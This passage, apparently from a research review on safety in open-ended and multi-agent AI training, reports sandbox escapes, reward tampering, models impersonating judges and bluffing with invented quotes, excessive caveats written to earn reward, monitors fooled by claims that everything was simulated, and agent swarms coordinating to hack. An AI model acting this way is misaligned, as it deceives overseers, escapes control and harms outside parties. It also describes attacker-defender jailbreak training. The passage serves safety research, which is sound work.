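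Monitors also need evidence that the agent can't explain away. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, and the monitor also treated it that way. The firewall in the ROME case didn't have this weakness because it examined only network traffic.

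Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning, and found no other incident as severe as the four. This is some reassurance about its past training, but the search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so it could have missed a case that left none. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

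Isolation slows training and makes it less realistic. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them, and some stayed closed for longer. An isolated agent also can't learn from real websites or real customers, so the developer has to build substitutes. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that agents trained in a simulation may fail in the real world because of details the simulation left out. They suggest training agents in a simple simulation and then testing them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. This is much faster and safer than a real trial, though it can't reveal a problem that both simulations leave out.

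### Checking the rules and rewards

A perfectly isolated agent can still learn bad habits from its reward. To see how far such habits spread, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's own training environments that had turned out to allow cheating. Anthropic then tested the model in simulated situations where another language model stood in for the computers.

The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The 80 flawed environments were far worse than a normal training mixture, so the experiment does not show how ordinary training turns out. But it is good evidence that a habit of cheating can spread well beyond the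 tasks where a model learned it. Proposers in self-play wrote useless theorems, which wasted computing power, and the same behavior in a richer environment might therefore do more harm.

The obvious remedy is to inspect every environment and reward before training starts. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to do this. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and used them again only after they were repaired. Before that, the company had been producing environments faster than it could check them.

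This review found real flaws. Anthropic believes the review made its models safer, but other parts of the training changed too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the review. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

In self-play, reviewers would have to keep checking what the reward encourages as the agents improve, because each agent trains alongside others that keep changing even if the scoring rule does not. A trading game might be safe while all the traders are weak, then reward market manipulation once one becomes skilled enough to try it.

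Some parts of the system should be beyond the agents' control. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose fixed limits on what a self-improving system may change. For example, a coding agent could suggest new skills but could not edit its security tests or widen its own permissions. A person or a separate system would also have to approve each change. These are sensible precautions, but they come from a survey, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that how well they work depends on the threat and on whether the limits can be enforced.

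Penalising an agent whenever the monitor stops it carries the same risk as penalising written reasoning, since the agent might learn only to attempt escapes that the monitor misses. Anthropic says it adapted its training monitor to avoid encouraging evasion. One way to do this would be to discard the interrupted attempt so that it doesn't affect the agent's reward, but the agent would then learn nothing from being caught.

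People can also steer a run while it is in progress, which Ecoffet and colleagues call interactive search. A person might choose which agents to keep, change the rewards, stop a dangerous agent, or continue training a promising one separately, much as breeders do with animals. In earlier experiments, combining human choices with an automatic search for novelty made the search more efficient, but the experiments did not test whether the results were safer.

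The main drawback of interactive search is how much human attention it needs. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest reducing this with a preference model, which learns from a sample of human choices to predict the rest. A developer could show people a few thousand pairs of game recordings, ask which agent in each pair behaved better, and use the preference model to rate agents in millions of other games. But training would then reward agents for exploiting the preference model's mistakes as well as for beating each other. People would still need to check new recordings, particularly of agents the model rates highly.

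### Reviewing the tasks that agents set each other

In language-model self-play, the developer can filter the proposer's tasks before they reach the solver. Absolute Zero used a simple filter that rejected programs using certain risky software packages. A stricter filter would hold back any task that might teach a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a network.

People could not read all the tasks in a long training run. Suppose a proposer writes 1,500 tasks in each of 200 rounds, or 300,000 in total. At two minutes per task, one person would need 10,000 hours to read them, about five years of full-time work. A model could read them all and pass the suspicious ones to people.

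Suppose 300 of these tasks are dangerous, and the reviewing model catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 285 dangerous tasks and about 3,000 harmless ones. People could check these in around 110 hours, which is manageable, but only about 9% of the flagged tasks would be dangerous. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start dismissing real ones, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

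Reviewing models also have predictable weaknesses. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. On average, the models preferred the better answer in 36% to 54% of cases. With written criteria, they did so in 64% to 84%. Developers should therefore give a reviewing model explicit criteria, but even the best one was still wrong in about one in six cases. The test also covered only the quality of answers, and danger may be harder to judge.

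The 15 dangerous tasks that passed the filter in the example might not be a random selection. If the proposer earns reward only for tasks that pass, training will favour the kinds of task the filter tends to miss. Yu and colleagues propose regularly re-scoring a random sample of the data and withholding the whole batch if the new scores differ too much from the old ones. They also want a record of where all training data came from, so that a developer can block a corrupted source. They have not tested either safeguard.

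Gong and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a selection process favours risky options. They intended it for updates to a self-improving system, but it could also apply to batches of proposed tasks:

shift in risk = average risk of what the process selects − average risk of what it was offered

Suppose the proposer offers two batches. A copy of the solver trained on the first takes harmful actions in 10% of tests, and a copy trained on the second does so in 30%, for an average of 20%. If the selection process always picks the second batch, perhaps because its tasks are harder, selection raises the rate 10 percentage points above that average. To calculate this shift, the developer has to keep the rejected batches and train a copy of the solver on each, so it would be practical only for an occasional sample.

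A filter that checks tasks one at a time can miss the skills they teach in combination. Reading old code, finding its errors and writing inputs that trigger them are standard exercises for programmers, but a solver that mastered all three might also be good at attacking software. Steering the proposer towards a harmless subject doesn't solve this, since *CompassPlay* aimed at coding and produced a larger gain in mathematics. Filtering is harder still in systems such as SPADE, where each proposed task is a complete environment with its own rules and scoring.

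Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether "selective discovery" is possible, meaning an open-ended search that finds many good things without ever trying a catastrophic one. Selective discovery would guide the search so that it never produces a dangerous agent, whereas most safety tests examine an agent after it exists.

They propose two ways to measure progress. In the simpler one, a search has to find as many new ways of moving a robot as possible without ever testing one that makes the robot hit a wall. The other uses a search that keeps its best result in each of many categories. Researchers would list wanted and forbidden categories, and the search would have to find good results in the wanted ones without producing any good results in the forbidden ones. It might use relationships between categories, for example by avoiding those close to a forbidden one.

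Ecoffet and colleagues present these as research problems and have no results for them. Both also depend on a list of dangers written in advance. The list would help with known hazards, such as designing toxins, but it cannot include a capability that nobody foresaw. Both could also rule out a lot of harmless exploration, because the more certain a developer wants to be of avoiding a forbidden category, the more of the harmless territory around it they have to exclude from the search.

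### Pausing the run and keeping old versions

A developer can also pause training after a set amount of computing and continue only if the latest checkpoint passes its tests. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, required tests after every twofold increase. Both companies have since revised their policies.

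If the researchers in the hide-and-seek experiment had used such a schedule, pausing first at 25 million games and again after each fourfold increase, they would have stopped at 100 million and 400 million. The pause at 400 million would have shown them box surfing soon after it appeared, at about 380 million. If they had first paused at 30 million games, the later pauses would have fallen at 120 million and 480 million, and surfing would have gone unchecked for 100 million games. Such a schedule limits how long a new skill can go unnoticed, but the limit grows as the run continues. Pauses at equal intervals would keep the limit constant but would require more of them.

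The developer also has to decide which computing to count. Suppose the base model took 100 units to train and self-play adds 20. The total rises only 1.2-fold, so a policy that requires a test after each fourfold increase would not require one here, even if most of the surprising skills came from those last 20 units. The count should restart from zero when self-play begins.

Pausing training for tests is expensive because the computers may stand idle. Ten pauses of two days each would lengthen a 60-day run by a third. The developer could let training continue while people test a copy, but the agents would have trained further by the time testers found a problem. A reasonable compromise would be to continue training during routine tests and stop if one of them showed a problem. No experiment has yet compared such schedules in self-play, so any choice of interval between tests is partly a guess.

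A pause is also of little use unless someone has decided beforehand what would end the run. A team that has already spent a large sum will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Gong and colleagues' separation of proposal and approval applies here too, since the people who want the training to succeed should not be the only ones deciding whether it continues.

When a test finds a problem, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

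This is the best evidence that returning to a checkpoint is practical in a large commercial run, and the team lost little training by doing so. It worked because the habit was visible in the model's writing and the team noticed it within days. Anthropic did not detect a tendency to cheat in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more work.

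Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training, even with the extra data needed to resume a run. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes, so 100 copies need 6 terabytes. The extra data takes up several times more space than the parameters.

Self-play makes it harder to undo a bad update, because restoring an earlier version of one model may not remove its influence on the rest of the system. Its opponents have adapted to it, the stock of past opponents contains its later versions, and the proposer may have learned to write tasks that suit it. If the developer restored only the solver, the solver could relearn the unwanted skill from the others. A checkpoint therefore has to include all the agents, tasks and settings from the same moment. Gong and colleagues recommend recording what each update was based on and what later depended on it,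 so that a developer can trace the effects of a bad update and retest whatever inherited them.

### Safety before release, and the cost to novelty

In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), Sheth and colleagues argue that developers and researchers must address the risks of open-ended systems before large-scale use. They say such systems become less predictable, may develop unwanted goals, and grow harder to control as they move beyond what their designers assumed. They doubt that existing safety methods, developed for models with fixed tasks, will be enough.

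A paper first published in 2025 lists many possible safeguards. One is layered oversight, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more, with people as the final layer. Another is a complexity budget, which would stop a system from producing things too complicated for people to understand. The paper also suggests running a second open-ended system to discover what harm the first might do later. It argues for research on these ideas but reports no experiments with them.

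The case for checking models before release is strong, but checks at that point come too late to prevent some harms. The ROME agent's mining took place during training, and a model can do damage inside the company developing it before customers use it. Open-ended agents may also keep learning after release, so a test covers only the version tested. Gong and colleagues therefore propose keeping each updated version separate from the one in use until it passes its own tests.

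Sheth and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that too much safety work would hold the field back. Open-ended training is valuable because it finds things nobody asked for, and each restriction limits what it can find. Critics could add that today's systems are too weak to do much harm, or that open-ended systems can't be controlled at all, so trying is pointless.

The claim about weak systems became less convincing in 2026, when models broke into real companies' systems. Those four incidents also weaken the claim that control is pointless, because Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them all.

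The loss of novelty is a more serious objection to oversight. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate it with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, while in the other a central agency decides what they may study and share. The second will probably make little progress, but the first may also discover and spread new weapons. The researchers don't know how to get most of the benefit with little of the danger, and they offer few firm recommendations.

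They also question whether close control is always desirable. In their example of evolution, people came to value art, justice and love, and can reject the goals that evolution gave them. If humans had followed those goals strictly, much of what we care about would not exist. An open-ended system might likewise produce agents with better values than their training reward encourages, but it could also produce agents with worse ones, and the human example gives no way to predict which. A developer who hopes that good values will appear unprompted still needs a way to stop the run if they don't.

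The objection that oversight reduces novelty applies mainly to controls that restrict the search itself, such as task filters, forbidden categories and complexity budgets. Sandboxes, pauses and saved checkpoints don't rule out any idea the agents could try inside their world, although a sandbox does narrow that world.

Even direct restrictions can help a search. The guide model in Bailey and colleagues' self-play rejected convoluted theorems, and the solver proved slightly more of its targets as a result. R-Diverse restricted repetition and kept improving for longer. But agents with detailed hand-written rewards did worse in sumo and Capture the Flag. These examples suggest that ruling out useless or harmful results hurts performance less than prescribing how agents should succeed. However, none of the restrictions concerned safety, and a dangerous skill may be much harder to separate from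 a valuable one than a convoluted theorem is from a good one. For example, a model has to be able to find security flaws to help repair them.

### What laws and company policies require

Existing rules are most specific about what developers must do at release, but some also apply during development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on large developers of the most capable models. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they must publish a framework covering how they assess catastrophic risks, protect the parameters of unreleased models and govern internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that they may redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets or security.

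A developer also has to publish a report before or when it releases a new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a large developer must include the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. The law requires less for models used inside the company. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

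SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it does not require developers to test at particular points in training, isolate their agents or review the tasks that models set each other. The law would therefore oblige a company to carry out compute-based pauses only if the company had written them into its framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a model can fall under the law before its release. The text published by the New York State Senate also says that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in both development and deployment, but this is a statement of purpose and doesn't require tests during training. The law firm Davis Polk finds that amendments brought the act closer to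 SB 53, with similar published frameworks covering risk thresholds, security and internal governance.

New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 normally gives them 15 days. An unexpected skill does not in itself count as such an incident. Under SB 53, even a model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

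The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, covers training in the most detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, asks signatories to set trigger points for lighter tests during development, based on measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. A fuller assessment follows before the model goes on the market. Signatories also agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The EU's disclosure rules also differ from California's. Developers must report directly to regulators, not to the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

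SB 53 and the EU code would require different things in the imagined run of 10,000 updates, where the model's success at finding security flaws jumped from 2% to 20% by update 3,500. A developer large enough for SB 53 to apply could continue training without telling anyone outside the company that day. If it assessed the danger from internal use, a summary might reach the state about three months later. A company that had signed the EU code would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable before continuing, but it would have set its own trigger points, and the next one might be at update 5,000.

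## Can multi-agent training make AI systems safer?

Training models against each other can make a language model harder to misuse, and it can help a weak judge supervise a stronger model. Researchers have shown both in experiments, mostly with small models or on problems with known answers. However, these methods also train a skilled attacker or a persuasive critic. There is much less evidence for proposals to make agents obedient or cooperative through the design of their environment.

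### Training an attacker and a defender together

Developers usually look for requests that trick a model into doing harm, then train the model to refuse them. Attackers can then look for new tricks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a different team from the one behind SPADE, combine the two steps in a method named Self-RedTeam. One language model plays both attacker and defender, and each round has four steps:

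1. The attacker receives a plain request. Half of the requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The other half only look similar, such as one for a program that reads public government files.
2. The attacker rewrites the request, making a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, while keeping its original intent.
3. The defender answers the rewritten request. Neither role sees the other's reasoning.
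4. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. Training then adjusts the shared network.

The defender's main reward has two parts, one for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1 point, the scores are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Avoiding harm | Refusing correctly | Total |
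|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a safe answer without refusing | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Helps | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helps | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker earns the opposite score, so it can also win by provoking a needless refusal. This discourages the defender from simply refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simpler version of the game, every answer is safe at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In this version, a plain refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less than 0. The defender can always score 0 by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must average at least 0. If some request still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could do better by sending only that request, which would push the average below 0, so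 the state would not be an equilibrium.

"Safe" here means only that the scoring model rates the answer as safe. Training may also never reach an equilibrium, because self-play can cycle through the same strategies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. The table shows results for two models that had already received standard safety training.

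| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests that succeed | 74.2% | 37.2% | 67.5% | 21.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 21.7% | 10.6% | 54.0% | 23.9% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions | 36.9% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 21.4% |

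These are large improvements, but more than a third of the disguised requests still worked on the Qwen model. Attacks that another AI system planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded against that model 66% of the time, down only slightly from 76%.

The summary of *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk by one of the researchers (Jaques, 2025), gives a stronger result of 95% fewer harmful outputs with only 5% more refusals. The 95% reduction matches Llama's result on undisguised requests in one benchmark, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, but the rate for disguised requests in the same benchmark fell by 60%.

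Training against an adapting attacker made a Qwen defender more resistant to disguised requests than training on a fixed set of attacks. The defender complied with 37.2% of these requests after self-play, compared with 50.5% after training on the fixed set. Both versions were also trained on ordinary conversation, which preserved their usefulness. Without that training, self-play reduced compliance further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on general instructions dropped to 21.0%. Some of the safety gain therefore came with a loss of usefulness, and the researchers chose a compromise.

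### Adding a third learner

A classifier that stays fixed during training may have blind spots that the other players can exploit. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains an evaluator alongside the attacker and defender. The three start as copies of the same model and learn in turn. The attacker is rewarded for succeeding against several different models and penalized for repeating itself. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal, and 1 for a safe and helpful answer. The evaluator learns to distinguish these three kinds of answer from labels that a panel of other models chose by majority vote.

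The success rate of attacks on the 14B defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one benchmark and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. Its scores on tests of coding, science, mathematics and instruction-following each changed by less than 1 point. These tests don't measure whether it refused harmless requests more often, which would make it less useful.

The evaluator's accuracy also varied by model, from 98.2% for the 14B model to 64.3% for the 8B and 56.2% for the 4B. Tan and colleagues warn that this kind of closed loop may amplify an evaluator's errors over time.

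### The attacker is a product too

The training that protects the defender also produces a better attacker. The 14B attacker in TriPlay-RL raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 21.8% to 67.8%. Joint training also made the attackers' methods more varied. In Self-RedTeam, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the attacker trained through self-play used no single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

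Tan and colleagues also trained an attacker without the joint training or the penalty for repetition. It succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model, but only 0.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. With both in place, the rates were 85.4% and 6.6%. Training against an opponent that adapts broadens the attacker's search for weaknesses, which makes it more useful for safety testing but also more dangerous if stolen.

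TriPlay-RL's attacker is a separate model, so the developer can keep it private. Self-RedTeam trains a single network to both attack and defend, so if developers released it as a defender, a user might find instructions that make it produce attacks. Tan and colleagues expect that training a model to attack would probably weaken its own safety. Self-RedTeam's benchmark results suggest that practice at defending can outweigh this effect, at least when people use the model as a defender.

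### Debate before a weaker judge

Attack-and-defence training works best when a classifier can recognise harm. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant for harder cases, in which the judge knows less than the models it supervises. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. Proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, in which case training the systems to win would also train them to be honest.

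An early test of such training had modest but encouraging results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters trained against each other. It found no such benefit when a single model learned to persuade the judge without an opponent.

The strongest evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained one Gemini model to play two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

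For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob. Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers eventually fell, a clear case of reward hacking. For example, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of the solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training.

With Bob taking part, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and then stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra 2 points, because on a task with no known answers, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

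Bob had to learn alongside Alice for this to work. In early trials, training Alice through debates with a fixed critic worked no better than training Alice alone. The researchers also matched earlier and later versions of the two roles against each other and found no clear sign of the cycling that can stall progress in self-play.

Bob's behaviour is less reassuring. The standard instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob was rewarded for any criticism that convinced the judge. By late in training, Bob rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from Alice. The same network was therefore learning to mislead as Bob while it learned to give more accurate answers as Alice.

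The method also depended on limiting Bob's criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit is crude, since some real errors take longer to explain.

### Arguments that are hard to check

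An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to show the judge where. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime, and splits the claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. At least one of these must be false, but finding it could take longer than either debater has.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) discusses a case like this and proposes a different kind of debate, in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. A mathematical proof supports the method, but the proof assumes that the debaters play close to their best, which real training may not achieve.

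In prover–verifier games, a prover writes a solution and a weaker verifier checks it, so training favours solutions that are easy to check. This can reduce accuracy, because the prover has to learn to be correct and easy to follow at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates these jobs by keeping the solver fixed and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form the verifier can check. The translations became easier to follow without reducing accuracy, but the researchers had not yet measured the improvement with human readers.

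### When a judge benefits from debate

A debate can help only if the judge uses it well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested finished models on coding and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a standard measure of accuracy. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

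*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

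Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. None of these debaters had been trained to win, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would resist a critic like Bob.

### Training for obedience and shared norms

Debate and attack training both reward particular answers. Ngo, who argued that competition could produce dangerous motives, also proposed in *Multi-agent safety* to change the environment in which agents develop. People would give agents instructions inside the simulation, and the agents would receive large rewards for obeying and penalties for disobeying.

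These instructions should often conflict with what the agents already tend to do. For example, an agent that hoards food might be told to give it away. If it were only told to gather more, the reward would strengthen hoarding as much as obedience. Ngo suggests including some orders that people would never want an agent to follow in real life, so that obedience doesn't depend on the content of the order.

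Commenters on the post pointed out that an agent might obey only because it expects to be deleted otherwise, and stop once the threat is gone. They also noted that it might treat obedience as a way to get resources, which is the same kind of pretence that Ngo feared from later training. Ngo hopes that starting this training early would help, at 20% of the way through rather than 99%.

Another of Ngo's proposals divides agents into planners and workers. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task it can't complete alone. The worker shares the planner's reward but receives only short commands from the planner. Because the planner's instructions change during the task, the worker does best if it keeps listening for new commands. Each worker would serve many planners, so that it would learn in general to work out what others want.

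Designers can also encourage cooperation by choosing which agents meet. Suppose that helping costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 3. Let p be the chance that a helper's partner also helps, and q the chance that a non-helper's partner helps. Then:

- A helper averages 3p − 1.
- A non-helper averages 3q.

Suppose agents are trained in pairs, and helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives its partner 3. Let p be the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, and q the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper. Helpers score higher on average than non-helpers only if p − q is greater than 1/3. With random pairing, p and q are equal, so helpers do worse. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.3, helpers average 1.1 points and non-helpers 0.9, so training would favour helping. Some biological models of altruism work in a similar way.

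Groups of agents may also enforce rules themselves. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* cites work by Gillian Hadfield and others on learning group norms as the central example of a safety technique that depends on having several agents. Norms could save designers from writing every rule. For example, agents that shared a resource learned to punish those who took too much. But a group may learn norms that its designers don't want. In Among Us, the crewmates' convention was to stay silent. A group could also learn to punish members for revealing information to people.

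In *Shaping safer goals*, the introduction to a series that includes the obedience proposals, Ngo calls them "speculative brainstorming". They are ideas for experiments, and relying on them as safeguards without testing them would be a mistake.

### What the tame foxes show

Ecoffet and colleagues cite foxes that became tame within 30 generations of selective breeding as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. Evolution had not selected foxes for friendliness to humans, but direct selection produced it fairly quickly. This is a reason to doubt that the motives an AI system acquires in a long first phase of training must be permanent.

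The fox comparison is weaker as a guide to training AI agents. The breeders could see how foxes behaved towards people, but agents in a simulation mostly deal with each other, so their behaviour towards people may never affect which of them training favours. The foxes also didn't have to outcompete each other while the breeders selected them for tameness. In competitive training, a reward for obedience would have to work against a continuing reward for winning.

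Deception is a bigger difference. A capable language model might be able to work out which behavior its trainers are selecting for and fake it until training ends, which a fox bred for tameness can't do.

### Does good conduct carry over to people?

Some safe behaviour learned from other AI systems carries over to prompts written by people. Self-RedTeam's defender trained against attacks that its own network generated, but it also became more resistant to "Do Anything Now" attacks, a type of prompt that people devised and shared online. This is direct evidence of transfer, but only for recognising and refusing harmful requests. It does not show that the model became more honest or more concerned about the people it dealt with.

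Other kinds of behaviour transfer too, including unwelcome ones. The hidden-role games in He et al. also made a model more evasive in ordinary conversations, and El and Zou's training on a simulated audience made a model more persuasive to real people. Developers therefore can't assume that only good behaviour will transfer.

Cooperation between agents may not benefit people outside the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another incident, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious software. These cases involved models working together after training, so they are not evidence that joint training caused the behaviour. But they show that a test of how well agents cooperate with each other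 could give high scores to agents that coordinate to harm others.

The planner-and-worker proposal faces the same difficulty. A worker that reliably obeys AI planners might not obey people, whose requests are often vague and whose reactions are much slower. Training with people would help, but they could take part in only a small share of the millions of interactions a long training run might require.

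To measure this gap, researchers could train two groups of agents from the same base model, one with shared rewards and the other with opposing rewards. They could then test the agents in situations where honesty puts them at a disadvantage, with people as partners in half the cases and unfamiliar AI agents in the other half. If shared rewards made the agents more honest only with AI partners, the training would have taught loyalty to other agents rather than general honesty.
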